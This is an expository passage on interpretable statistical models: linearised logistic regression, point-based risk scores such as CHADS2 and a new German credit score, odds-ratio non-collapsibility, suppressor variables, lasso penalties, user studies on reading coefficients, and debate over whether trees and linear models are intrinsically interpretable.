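### The linearised alternative

The linearised model in the experiment replaces the logistic curve with three straight pieces: a flat line at 0, a sloping line and a flat line at 1. Dervovic and colleagues proved that, among all functions made of three straight pieces, theirs is the closest to the logistic curve in squared error. It needs no retraining. One takes the coefficients of the trained logistic regression, divides them by about 5.2, and calculates

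probability = 1/2 + (*β*₀ + *β*₁*x*₁ + … + *β*ₚ*x*ₚ) / 5.2,

replacing anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. Each new coefficient is a change in probability. Alice and Bob's coefficient of 1.61 becomes 0.31, so one more unit of the feature adds 31 percentage points for either of them.

For the 100 loans, the linearised model predicts 8% for borrowers with neither problem, 42% for those with one and 77% for those with both. Each problem adds about 34 percentage points, whether or not the borrower has the other. This makes the model simpler to read, but its predictions no longer match the observed rates of 10%, 40% and 80%.

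Dervovic and colleagues measured the effect of linearising on public credit and bankruptcy datasets. Linearising plain logistic regression did not measurably change its AUC, the ranking measure introduced earlier with the pneumonia models. This is unsurprising, because the linearised model keeps cases in the same order except where it sets their probabilities to exactly 0 or 1. They also linearised more flexible additive models, which replace the straight-line effect of each feature with a curve or steps. This lowered AUC by about 0.003 and widened the average gap between predicted and observed rates by about 0.005.

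The more serious limit is that the linearised model turns every predicted risk below about 7% into 0 and every risk above about 93% into 1. A borrower with a 2% risk and one with a 6% risk would both get a prediction of 0, although a lender might reasonably charge them different interest rates. On data from the online lender Lending Club, about 80% of the linearised additive models' predictions were exactly 0 or 1. Dervovic and colleagues suggest making the sloping piece wider, which leaves fewer predictions at exactly 0 or 1 but approximates the logistic curve less closely.

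### Point scores

A point score keeps the logistic curve and spares the reader the calculation. It replaces the coefficients with small whole numbers of points and provides a table that converts each total into a risk. For the 100 loans, a borrower gets one point for a missed payment and one for high debt:

| Points | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk of default | 10% | 40% | 80% |

This is the same model as before. One point equals 1.79 on the log-odds scale, and the table replaces the logistic function. A reader can see from the table that the second point adds more risk than the first. Dervovic and colleagues did not test a point score with a risk table, so it is unknown how much of the gap such a table would close.

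*FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) traces point scores back to work on parole by Burgess in the 1920s, in which prisoners got between 0 and 21 points for their criminal history and personal circumstances. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) reproduces a well-known medical example, CHADS₂, which estimates the risk of stroke in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. A patient gets one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke or a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain. The predicted risk is 1.9% at 0 points, 2.8% at 1, 4.0% at 2, 5.9% at 3, 8.5% at 4, 12.5% at 5 and 18.2% at 6. Each point adds more risk than the one before, from 0.9 percentage points for the first to 5.7 for the sixth.

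A panel of experts chose the points in CHADS₂, whereas a machine-learning method produced 2HELPS2B, a score for the risk of seizures in hospital patients, from 5,427 long recordings of the brain's electrical activity. According to *BIRDs (Brief Potentially Ictal Rhythmic Discharges) watching during EEG monitoring*, a history of seizures and four patterns in the recording each count for one point, and a fifth pattern, BIRDs, counts for two. The risk is 5% at 0 points, 12% at 1, 27% at 2, 50% at 3, 73% at 4, 88% at 5, and above 95% at 6 or 7.

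These percentages come from a logistic regression that sets the log-odds equal to the score minus 3, so each point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A nurse can use the table without knowing this formula, but someone auditing the score can use it to check that BIRDs, which add two points, multiply the odds by about 7.4 at every level of risk.

Cut-offs make a score easier to use but discard information. In CHADS₂, a patient of 75 gets one point for age, while a patient of 74 gets none, the same as a patient of 40. For this reason, Molnar generally advises against dividing numerical features into categories.

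### A credit score that people can add up

In March 2026, SCHUFA, a credit bureau with data on about 68 million people in Germany, introduced a score that consumers can calculate themselves (Fiedler, 2026, *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*). SCHUFA awards points on twelve criteria, for a total between 100 and 999. The previous method used about 250 data points, according to the law firm PwC Legal.

One of the twelve criteria is whether a person has failed to pay a bill or loan as agreed. SCHUFA's *Payment disruption criteria* gives 264 points to someone with no such record. Someone who has just settled an overdue debt gets 100 points, which rises to 135 after one year and 152 after two. While a debt is outstanding, SCHUFA calculates no score and instead informs inquiring companies of the unpaid debt. A person who settles a debt today can work out from these rules that in two years they will still have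 112 fewer points than someone with no such record.

SCHUFA calls this the world's first completely transparent credit score. In *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score?*, SCHUFA says that about 25% of its corporate customers use it and that it expects about 50% to do so by the end of 2026. Until a lender switches, its decision may be based on a different score from the one a consumer adds up.

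People have also complained that they do not understand the new score. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), analyses cases that people brought to advice centres between March and May 2026. One man had more than 300,000 euros available and no debts, and could not accept his score of 695. Others asked why moving house or switching to a cheaper bank account should lower their score. The advice centres picked out striking cases, so vzbv warns that these cases cannot show how common such problems are.

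Many of these people knew, or could look up, that an old credit card brings points, but saw no reason why it should. That reason would have to come from evidence on how people with and without old credit cards repay their debts, not from the score's arithmetic. Some complaints were about the change from the old score to the new one. Knowing the new points does little to explain that change, because the two scores use different criteria and scales.

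### How to choose the points

The traditional way to make a point score from data is to fit a logistic regression and round its coefficients. This can distort the predictions. Rounding the loan model to the nearest whole numbers gives an intercept of −2 and two coefficients of 2, which changes the predicted risks from 10%, 40% and 80% to 12%, 50% and 88%. Dividing both coefficients by 1.79 before rounding gives one point each and avoids the error, provided the risk table accounts for the new scale. With many unequal coefficients, there may be no single divisor that works as well.

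Liu and colleagues give an example in which rounding turns coefficients of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15 into 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Half of the features drop out, and the largest coefficient becomes equal to the next two. The coefficients were already distorted before rounding, because the usual technique for getting a model with few features shrinks all the coefficients towards zero.

Ustun and Rudin avoid rounding by searching for whole-number points directly. Their method, RiskSLIM, looks for the points that minimize

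average logistic loss + *C*₀ × (number of features with nonzero points),

where the user chooses the penalty *C*₀ and the allowed range of points, for example −5 to 5. The user can also add requirements, such as a maximum number of features. This is a hard search problem, but when the program finishes, it provides a certificate that no other score meeting the requirements has a lower value. If a certified score still predicts badly, the requirements were too strict for the data. With a rounded score, one could not tell whether the requirements or the rounding was at fault. Ustun and Rudin report that RiskSLIM consistently produced scores as good as the best alternatives within minutes on six public datasets.

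According to Liu and colleagues, RiskSLIM becomes slow when there are many features. Their method, FasterRisk, is faster but does not provide the certificate. It finds a good logistic regression with few features, then collects others that use different features and fit almost as well. It multiplies each model's coefficients by a range of constants and rounds them one at a time, checking the effect on the loss. This takes minutes and gives the user many scores to choose from.

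They illustrate this with two scores for the risk that a breast lesion is malignant. Both give 4 points for an irregular shape, −5 for a clearly defined margin, 2 for a spiky margin and 3 for being 60 or older. One also subtracts 2 points for an oval shape, while the other adds 1 point for being 45 or older. On patients whose data were not used to build the scores, their AUCs were 0.853 and 0.859. A doctor can choose whichever score fits better with medical knowledge, but because the AUCs are so close, the data give little reason to prefer one account of the risk over the other. Breiman raised this problem about regressions, and it also arises with models this small.

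The risk table needs checking as well as the points. In the first of these scores, the table gives a risk of 71.4% for any total of 5 or more. A woman over 60 with an irregular, spiky lesion has 9 points, so the table puts her risk at 71.4%, but continuing the table's pattern would put it at about 89%.

Later methods change what the search optimizes or how the cut-offs are chosen. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (Chi and Birbil, 2026) chooses whole-number points by how useful the resulting decisions are over a range of risk thresholds. It reports high net benefit on public datasets and a large credit dataset, with competitive ranking and calibration. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) builds the score from rules that each compare one feature with one cut-off. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*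 (2026) describes a method by Molero-Río and D'Ambrosio that selects the cut-offs and the points together.

Researchers also disagree about how simple the points need to be. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) argues that terms such as +5 and −3 make mental arithmetic harder and may lead to mistakes under time pressure, and it favours short checklists in which every item counts for one point. The loan score already has this form because its two coefficients are equal. In 2HELPS2B, this simplification would give BIRDs the same weight as a history of seizures, although 69% of the patients with BIRDs in the study had seizures.

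## Why a coefficient depends on the other features, and what happens as features are added

In the model of the 100 loans, a missed payment multiplies the odds of default by 6. If the lender retrains the model on the same loans without the high-debt feature, the odds ratio for a missed payment rises to 9.3. Without that feature, the odds ratio compares all 40 borrowers who had missed a payment, of whom 28 defaulted, with all 60 who had not, of whom 12 defaulted. The odds of default are 28/12 in the first group and 12/48 in the second, and dividing the first by the second gives 9.3.

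The odds ratio changes because the two problems tend to occur together. Of the borrowers with a missed payment, 75% also had high debt, compared with 33% of the others. With debt in the model, the coefficient for a missed payment compares borrowers with the same level of debt. If debt is left out, the coefficient also includes some of the risk associated with debt.

Both figures are correct, but for different comparisons. A lender who knows only a borrower's payment history should use 9.3, and one who also knows about the debt should use 6. Someone who applies 9.3 to two borrowers with equal debt misunderstands the model. Even when interpreted correctly, neither figure shows that missing a payment causes default.

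### Unrelated features can change each other's odds ratios

Now suppose that each of the four groups contains 25 of the 100 loans, and the default rates are still 10%, 40%, 40% and 80%. Dropping high debt lowers the odds ratio for a missed payment from 6 to 4.5, even though high debt is now equally common among borrowers with and without a missed payment. Borrowers with no missed payment have an average risk of 25%, or odds of 1/3, and those with one have an average risk of 60%, or odds of 3/2.

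Statisticians call this property of the odds ratio non-collapsibility. An odds ratio of 6 turns a risk *p* into 6*p*/(1 + 5*p*). It raises a risk of 10% to 40% and a risk of 40% to 80%, so the average of the two rises from 25% to 60%. Applying the same odds ratio directly to a risk of 25% gives 67%. The results differ because the formula describes a curve. *Making apples from oranges* (Daniel, Zhang and Farewell, 2020) points out that the curve has to bend to keep probabilities between 0 and 1.

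The effect can be large. In an example from Daniel and colleagues, researchers assign a treatment at random, so treated and untreated patients don't differ systematically in anything else. The treatment multiplies every patient's odds of the outcome by 10, but patients' risks without treatment vary widely because of another feature. If the model leaves out that feature, the treatment's odds ratio drops from 10 to about 1.6.

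Differences in risk do not have this problem. In the evenly spread loans, a missed payment adds 30 percentage points of risk for borrowers without high debt and 40 for those with it. The average is 35, which is also the difference between 25% and 60%. In *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework*, Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki (2016) give weights that always allow such averaging for causal risk differences and risk ratios, and show that no such general weights exist for the odds ratio.

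Non-collapsibility is separate from confounding, which arises when the groups being compared also differ in something else that affects the outcome. Both affect the original 100 loans, where leaving debt out of the model raises the odds ratio from 6 to 9.3. Half of those borrowers have high debt. If that share were the same among borrowers with and without a missed payment, non-collapsibility alone would lower the odds ratio from 6 to 4.5, as in the evenly spread loans. The share differs between the two groups because the features overlap, and this confounding raises the odds ratio from 4.5 to 9.3.

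Students often learn to detect confounding by adding a feature and checking whether the estimate changes. *Rothman diagrams* (2023) criticizes this practice because the change also reflects non-collapsibility and any real variation in the association between groups. *Collapsibility in case-control studies* (Pearce, 2026) discusses the same problem in studies that start from people who already have a disease. A reader who takes the fall from 6 to 4.5 as proof of confounding misunderstands the model's scale and so draws a false conclusion about the world.

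### Features that overlap almost completely

Suppose the lender buys debt records from two credit bureaus that agree about every borrower. A model with both records can give the whole coefficient of 1.79 to one bureau, split it evenly, or use 3.00 for one and −1.21 for the other. Only the sum of the two coefficients affects the predictions, so all these versions fit equally well and training has no unique solution. If the bureaus disagree about a few borrowers, there may be a single best version, but it depends heavily on those few borrowers. A slightly different sample could change both coefficients a lot while hardly changing most predictions.

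The coefficient of −1.21 describes how the prediction changes when one bureau reports high debt and the other's report stays the same. If the two bureaus always agree, this never occurs in the data, so the coefficient does not mean that high debt is protective.

A milder case is the model of New York apartment prices that Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) used in the experiments in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. The model has a negative weight on the total number of rooms, which the researchers attribute to correlation with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. If the bedrooms, bathrooms and floor area stay the same, an extra room makes the rooms smaller on average, so the weight can be negative even if buyers don't dislike having more rooms. The researchers suspected that some participants found the negative weight confusing or thought it was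 a mistake.

### Useful features that are unrelated to the outcome

A feature can have a large coefficient even if it has no association with the outcome. Suppose a blood marker is normally 40 in women and 50 in men, and a disease that is equally common in both sexes raises it by 10. A reading of 50 could come from a sick woman or a healthy man. Subtracting 10 from every man's reading makes the two sexes comparable, so an accurate model gives a negative weight to being male. Sex is a suppressor variable here, meaning that it doesn't predict the disease by itself but lets the model remove irrelevant variation from another feature.

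The numbers are invented, but the example comes from Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. They warn that a clinician who sees the weight may wrongly conclude that sex is associated with the disease or even causes it. The weight is still correct for a narrower comparison, since men are less likely to be ill than women with the same reading.

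*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives the simplest version in symbols. Let *s* be the quantity of interest and *d* an unrelated disturbance. The model receives

*x*₁ = *s* + *d* and *x*₂ = *d*.

It recovers *s* exactly as *x*₁ − *x*₂, with weights of 1 and −1. The two weights are equally large, although *x*₂ contains only the disturbance. If *x*₂ recorded the disturbance at half its size, the weight on *x*₂ would have to be −2, and the uninformative feature would appear twice as important as the informative one.

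This problem matters in brain imaging, where researchers use linear models to find brain activity related to a task. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, mention a surgeon who needs to know where a function originates to decide where to remove brain tissue. They propose replacing each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output, which measures how much the two vary together. In the example above, the output *s* has a positive covariance with *x*₁ and zero covariance with *x*₂, because *s* and *d* are unrelated.

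The covariance describes how a feature and the output vary together in the data, so it cannot replace the weight for every purpose. If a clerk records a patient's sex wrongly, the weight gives the resulting change in the model's score, whereas a reader relying on the covariance would wrongly conclude that there is none. Separate explanation tools may not help with suppressors either. Wilming and colleagues trained logistic regressions on artificial images in which they knew which pixels were related to the class. Most of the explanation methods they tested could not distinguish those pixels from suppressors.

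Wilming and colleagues argue that suppressors refute the common view that linear models are easy to interpret. This seems too strong if interpreting a model means knowing how it calculates its output, since the weights show exactly that. But their argument holds for the many readers who want to know which features are related to the outcome.

### Putting features on the same scale

A coefficient depends on its feature's units, so analysts often rescale features before comparing coefficients. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) treats a larger coefficient as a larger contribution to the prediction if the features are on the same scale. A common method is standardization, which measures each feature in units of its own standard deviation.

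Standardization makes the coefficients also depend on the population. In the original loan model, a missed payment and high debt have equal coefficients of 1.79. After standardization, the coefficients are 0.88 for a missed payment and 0.90 for high debt, because the share of borrowers with high debt is closer to half, so that feature varies more. If only 5% of borrowers had missed a payment, that feature's standardized coefficient would be 0.39, even though a missed payment would still multiply an individual borrower's odds by 6. Standardization also doesn't solve the problem of overlapping features or suppressors.

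### Missing features that reverse a sign

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* uses flu vaccination to show how fragile coefficients can be. Vaccination may go with a higher or a lower risk of flu, depending on whether the model includes features for old age, infancy and weak immunity. These invented figures show how this can happen:

| Group | Vaccinated | Caught flu | Not vaccinated | Caught flu |
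|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable people | 80 | 16 (20%) | 20 | 6 (30%) |
| Everyone else | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| All | 100 | 17 (17%) | 100 | 14 (14%) |

Among both vulnerable people and everyone else, those who are vaccinated catch flu less often. But vulnerable people are more likely both to get vaccinated and to catch flu, so vaccinated people catch it more often overall. A logistic regression therefore gives vaccination a negative coefficient if it includes vulnerability and a positive one if it doesn't. Both coefficients describe these people correctly, but it would be wrong to conclude from the positive one that the vaccine causes flu.

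Asthma appeared protective in the pneumonia model for a similar reason. The model did not include the intensive care that asthmatic patients received after they arrived. Adding this care as a feature would not have solved the problem, because doctors needed the prediction before deciding whether to admit the patient. Here too, the negative weight correctly indicates that these patients died less often, but it would be wrong to conclude that asthma makes pneumonia less dangerous.

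Caruana and colleagues list several possible repairs for the neural networks in that project, such as training without asthmatic patients, removing the asthma feature, or recording every asthmatic patient as having died, which they note would confuse care with death. Removing a feature can also change the terms for correlated features when the model is retrained. If the model includes wheezing, for example, its weight could pick up part of the misleading pattern. Changing the asthma weight by hand leaves the other weights as they are, but the correct value has to come from medical knowledge because the records don't show how these patients would have fared with ordinary care.

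### Five, fifty and five thousand coefficients

Each coefficient depends on the other features, so a long list of coefficients is harder to understand than its length suggests. Five features form 10 pairs that a reader might check for overlap, 50 features form 1,225, and 5,000 form about 12.5 million.

With five coefficients, a person can work out a prediction on paper and keep the whole model in mind. With 50, a person can still read every coefficient and compare its sign with outside knowledge, but can hardly remember them all while judging a case. With 5,000, reviewing them for one minute each would take 83 hours. A reader can still look up any one coefficient and know how it affects every prediction, but it is harder to notice a misleading pattern like the one for asthma without already suspecting it.

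Caruana and colleagues built additive models with a few interactions at both of the larger sizes. Their pneumonia model has 56 terms, and they prefer to show doctors all of them. Their model of hospital readmission within 30 days uses 3,956 features and has more than 4,000 terms, so they show only the terms that contribute most to a particular patient's risk. They report that often fewer than 100 terms are relevant to a given patient.

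One of their patients has a predicted readmission risk of 93%. The four largest contributions come from the number of hospital stays ever and in the last 12, 6 and 3 months. A stay in the last three months counts in all four features, so their contributions are not separate reasons. The six largest terms together add about 1.5 to the log-odds. Going from the average risk of 9% to 93% takes an increase of about 5, so roughly 70% of the increase comes from the other terms. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that six terms don't fully explain the prediction. They also claim that people can fully understand the model as a whole, which is hard to accept when it has 4,000 terms.

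Much smaller differences in length may affect how easy people find a model to understand. In a survey in *Partially Interpretable Estimators (PIE)* (2021), people rated a linear model with 14 features as harder to understand than a model with six readable contributions and a small opaque part. The differences in ratings were small, and a rating doesn't show whether a person could use the model correctly.

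### How an L1 penalty removes features

One common way to shorten the list is an L1 penalty, also known as the lasso. The learning algorithm minimizes

average logistic loss + *λ*(|*β*₁| + … + |*β*ₚ|),

where the user chooses *λ*, and the intercept is usually exempt. Each unit of a coefficient's size costs *λ*, however small the coefficient is. Moving a coefficient away from zero is therefore worthwhile only if it initially lowers the loss by more than *λ* per unit. If not, the coefficient stays at exactly zero. A penalty on the squares of the coefficients works differently because its cost per unit almost disappears near zero, so it makes coefficients smaller but rarely removes them.

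For the original 100 loans, this threshold is 0.12, and both coefficients are zero when *λ* is at or above it. Starting from a model that predicts 40% for everybody, the loss initially falls by 0.12 per unit of the coefficient for a missed payment. This is the share of borrowers who missed a payment and defaulted, 0.28, minus the share expected if the two were unrelated, 0.4 × 0.4. The figure for high debt is 0.32 − 0.5 × 0.4, also 0.12.

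With *λ* at 0.06, both features stay in the model, but their coefficients shrink from 1.79 each to 0.77 and 0.74. The four predicted risks become 25%, 41%, 41% and 60%, compared with actual default rates of 10%, 40%, 40% and 80%. A reader who takes e^0.77, or about 2.2, as the odds ratio in the data would be far too low, because the actual ratio is about 6. Analysts usually choose *λ* by testing predictions on other data, and may then retrain the model on the remaining features without the penalty.

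A coefficient of zero, like a feature's absence from a tree, does not show that the feature is unrelated to the outcome. If the two credit bureaus' records nearly agree, the penalty may keep one and drop the other because of a few borrowers, even though the dropped record is about as informative. A small change in the data can similarly change a tree's first split. The features the penalty keeps may still include suppressors, since Haufe and colleagues found that the best predictions may require them.

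### Experiments with visible and hidden coefficients

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether fewer features and visible coefficients help people use a model. They ran four preregistered experiments in which a total of 3,800 participants, recruited through an online platform, estimated apartment prices on New York's Upper West Side with a model's help. The models were linear regressions, so their coefficients were in dollars rather than log-odds.

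In the first experiment, 1,250 people were divided at random among five groups of about 250. Four groups had a model with either two or eight features, and saw either its coefficients or only its inputs and prediction. The fifth group had no model. The two-feature model was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

Every participant saw all eight facts about each apartment. The two models gave the same rounded prediction for most apartments, so any difference between groups came from how the researchers presented the model. After ten practice apartments, participants guessed the model's prediction for each of twelve new ones, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

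People who saw the two-feature model's coefficients were best at guessing its predictions (*p* < 0.001). People who saw all eight coefficients did worst of the four groups, worse even than those who saw none. This supports the view that size affects simulatability, even with only eight features.

The researchers measured trust by how closely people's estimates followed the model. On ordinary apartments, they found no significant difference between the group that saw two coefficients and the group with the hidden eight-feature model (*p* = 0.5), though the first group reported slightly more confidence in the model, by 0.25 on a five-point scale. On average, people would have done better to accept the model's predictions.

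The researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet to test whether people would notice a model's error. The two-feature model predicts $1,516,000 for it, which is far too high because the model adds $350,000 for every bathroom even when there is only one bedroom. People who saw the coefficients, whether two or eight, corrected this prediction less than people who did not (*p* = 0.003). For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model's prediction. A second experiment with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high had similar results.

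In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and seeing the coefficients no longer made them worse at correcting errors. The fourth experiment, with 800 people and only the two-feature model, tested a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the coefficients again corrected the model less when there was no warning, but there was no significant difference when the warning was shown.

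Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people overlooked the strange apartment because the coefficients overloaded them with information. The effect of the warning fits this explanation. However, eight coefficients should overload people more than two, and the number of features had no strong effect on error detection. Perhaps seeing $350,000 for each bathroom also made the high price look justified. The participants were members of the public pricing apartments, so professionals or users of a logistic regression might behave differently.

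The researchers had seen from the model's coefficients that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they designed the invented apartment to exploit this. They were looking for inputs on which the model would fail, while the participants were trying to price one apartment at a time.

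## Reading a partition and reading a sum: how the two models differ, and a test with people

The decision tree and the logistic regression of the 100 loans make the same predictions: 10% for borrowers with neither problem, 40% for those with one and 80% for those with both. But a reader who knows only the predictions for borrowers with neither problem and with each problem alone can infer more from the logistic regression. If it has no interactions, each problem adds the same amount to the log-odds whether or not the borrower has the other, so the prediction for borrowers with both must be 80%. The reader can't work this out from the tree, because the leaf for those borrowers could hold any percentage.

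Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, bases a philosophical account of the two models on this difference. He asks what it takes to understand the function a trained model computes, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. This is close to Molnar's holistic level. Räz sets aside how training produced the function and whether it represents the world accurately. He treats understanding as a matter of degree. People understand the function better if, for example, they can say how changing an input would change the output, or can picture the function's shape.

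### Two ways to understand a function

According to Räz, people understand a linear model through the form of its formula, in which each feature makes its own contribution and the contributions add up. A given change in a feature also changes the output by the same amount wherever one starts, which is true only of linear models. Someone who knows how the model behaves at one point can therefore infer how it behaves everywhere, which Räz calls local-to-global inference. A person who could not see the coefficients could recover them from one baseline prediction and one more for each feature, or 21 predictions for 20 features.

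Because a tree has no such formula, its reader has to understand the partition, which is the division of all possible cases into regions, and then look up the prediction for each region. The diagram makes this possible because it describes every region by a short list of splits. If the regions were arbitrary boxes, they might have no simple description.

You can't infer a tree's prediction in one region from its prediction in another. A tree with 20 yes/no features could make a different prediction for each of the 1,048,576 combinations, so a person who could only ask for predictions would need all of them to know the whole model. Small changes to an input also reveal little. If a tree splits on income at $30,000, an applicant who earns $45,000 can vary the figure by several thousand dollars, see no effect and still not know where the cut-off is. Within a region, though, a tree is simpler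 than almost any linear model because its prediction is constant.

Räz points out that the two families share only the functions that give every case the same output, such as a tree with no splits. He is writing about numerical features; the overlap is larger with yes/no features. A tree that splits the 100 loans only on missed payments predicts 20% or 70%, and so does the linear model 0.20 + 0.50*a*. The two full loan models are also one function written in two ways. Because their predictions are identical, the difference in what a reader can infer has to come from how the model is written and from knowing what kind of model it is, which supports Räz's emphasis on form.

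### Log-odds and probabilities

Räz discusses models that predict quantities and leaves classification to later work. His account applies to logistic regression on the log-odds scale, where the model is a sum, but not on the probability scale, where the effect of a missed payment depends on the borrower's starting risk.

A reader can still use one point to draw conclusions about all others, but has to convert to odds and back, as Alice and Bob did in the example from Dervovic and colleagues. Without that conversion, the reader can infer only the direction of an effect at the other points.

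Now suppose the lender announces only "will default" or "will repay", with a cut-off at 50%. A missed payment then changes the announcement only for a borrower with high debt. The lender still calculates a sum, but applicants who see only the announcement see a partition. It has two regions, and the boundary between them is straight if the features are numerical.

### Models in between

Generalised additive models keep the sum but replace each straight-line effect with a curve:

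*f*(*x*) = *α* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + … + *f*ₚ(*x*ₚ).

Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model is of this kind, with some interactions added. Local-to-global inference is still partly possible, because raising age from 60 to 70 has the same effect whatever the other features are. But raising it from 70 to 80 may have a different effect, so a reader has to look at a whole curve for each feature instead of one number.

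Multivariate adaptive regression splines, or MARS, combine ideas from both families. A MARS model adds up terms such as max(0, age − 30), which is zero up to the age of 30 and then rises by one for each year. Such a term works partly like a split, because it affects only the cases on one side of a cut-off. MARS can also multiply these terms, so that one feature matters only when another is in a certain range. A reader can group the terms by how many features they involve and plot the simpler ones. MARS chooses the size of the model with a criterion that penalizes both features and splits. Räz observes that no theory establishes how many extra splits are as bad as one extra feature, so having few features and having few splits remain separate kinds of simplicity, even in a model that combines them.

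### The dispute over "intrinsically interpretable"

Researchers disagree about whether decision trees and logistic regression are interpretable without further conditions. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton argues that neither is, and that a deep tree or a linear model with very many features could be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also argues that linear models often need heavily engineered features to match a neural network's accuracy. A model with only a few such features may still be hard to understand.

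Räz accepts that understanding declines as the number of features grows, but he thinks this is true of all models. He also accepts that coefficients are fragile, as in the vaccination example. In his view, this affects what people can learn about the world from the model, but they may still understand the function perfectly well. He concludes that linear models are interpretable by nature and that trees are interpretable only when they are small. Because he treats understanding as a matter of degree, he does not have to say how many leaves count as small, so his account does not help someone who has to choose a number.

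*Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) sets a similar condition for trees and measures size by the number of features, the number of nodes and the maximum depth. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) calls the interpretability of trees a misconception, partly because researchers share no rigorous definition of interpretability and partly because a path can contain many conditions that its prediction does not need. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) argues that people who call a model interpretable rarely say which interpretations it allows, and that the standard reading of linear models assumes statistically independent features. The second objection is fair if someone reads a coefficient as an association in the data, but the coefficient's role in calculating the prediction does not depend on that assumption.

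Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, rejects the search for a single definition. She thinks that interpretability depends on the domain, and that an interpretable model is usually one whose form obeys constraints that make it useful to someone or consistent with what people know about the subject. Having few features is often a useful constraint for data in tables, but not everywhere. As Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges*, remark, few people would find an image classifier interpretable because it used only a few pixels. They describe the general task as minimizing

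average loss + *C* × (interpretability penalty),

subject to any further requirements of the domain. The penalty might count the leaves of a tree or, as in RiskSLIM, the features of a point score.

One such requirement could be that a missed payment never lowers the predicted risk. The prediction in one region of a tree can then limit the predictions in others. If borrowers with high debt and no missed payment have a predicted risk of 40%, those with high debt and a missed payment must have a predicted risk of at least 40%. Räz's claim that one region gives no information about the rest is therefore true of trees in general, but false of a tree designed to meet this requirement.

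Lipton and Räz agree that size limits understanding, so their dispute is largely about whether "intrinsically" makes sense for a property that a model can lose as it grows. Rudin's approach avoids the word, but if every domain sets its own constraints, a model could meet a weak one and be called interpretable even though nobody can follow its calculations. Rudin allows for this by describing a spectrum from fully transparent models to those with only light constraints on their form.

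### Overfitting is the wrong reason

Räz limits his claim to small trees because large ones can overfit, that is, fit accidental patterns in past cases that will not recur in new ones. He argues that a tree of unlimited size can fit any finite dataset perfectly, so it can agree with arbitrarily complex functions at those points. People cannot interpret such functions, so he concludes that they cannot interpret trees of unlimited size either. He writes that linear models "do not overfit the data to the same extent", and a little later that they intrinsically do not overfit at all.

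The stronger version is false. Suppose the lender replaces the two features with 99 columns of random numbers. A linear regression has 100 numbers to set, counting the intercept, and can generally reproduce all 100 outcomes exactly. A logistic regression could separate the defaults from the other loans equally well. The weaker version is true when there are few features. With one numerical feature, a linear model has two numbers to set, while a tree can split between every pair of neighbouring values and give each loan its own leaf.

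Even so, overfitting is not what makes a tree hard to grasp. Whether a model overfits depends on how well it predicts new cases, and Räz has set aside the relation between the model and the world. Suppose the risk of default depended on ten yes/no features in an irregular way, with a different rate for each of the 1,024 combinations. A tree with 1,024 leaves, trained on millions of past loans, would then predict new ones about as well as any model could, but no reader could keep it in mind. A small tree can be easy to read and still have doubtful cut-offs, as the prostate tree does.

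Even if we drop overfitting from the argument, Räz is right that trees need an extra condition. The number of features fixes the size of a linear model before training starts, while the size of a tree depends on the data and on when the learner stops. A designer has to limit the features to keep either model readable, but a tree also needs a limit on its leaves, because it can grow large even with only one feature to split on. This difference gives no reason to call a linear model with thousands of features interpretable by nature.

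### A test with 1,000 people

The philosophical arguments don't show how well people can use the two models in practice. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested this with 1,000 people from the online platform Prolific, who had at least a high school education and were paid $3.50 each. Every participant worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, in random order. The network had a single hidden layer of three nodes, which perform intermediate calculations between the inputs and the output.

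The researchers invented four datasets so that nobody could draw on prior knowledge. Each had two, three or five numerical features, with names such as *a* and *b*. All the datasets were simple enough for each type of model to classify every test case correctly.

Participants first had to run a model by hand to find its yes/no answer for a given input, which is one sense of simulatability. They saw the tree as an ordinary diagram. For the logistic regression, they filled in a worksheet that led them step by step through the weighted sum and the logistic function, using 2.7 for *e*, and they answered "yes" if the result was at least 0.5. For the neural network, they filled in a longer set of similar worksheets.

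In a second task, the researchers asked participants what the answer would be if one of the values were slightly different. Participants could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for redoing them. For each trained model, the researchers had chosen eight pairs of inputs so that people who guessed, or who repeated their first answer, would be right half the time.

The analysis covers the 930 participants who said that they had fully tried and who passed a simple addition test:

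| Correct answers out of 930 | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 717 (77%) | 592 (64%) | 556 (60%) |
| "What if" | 719 (77%) | 579 (62%) | 499 (54%) |
| Both | 594 (64%) | 425 (46%) | 337 (36%) |

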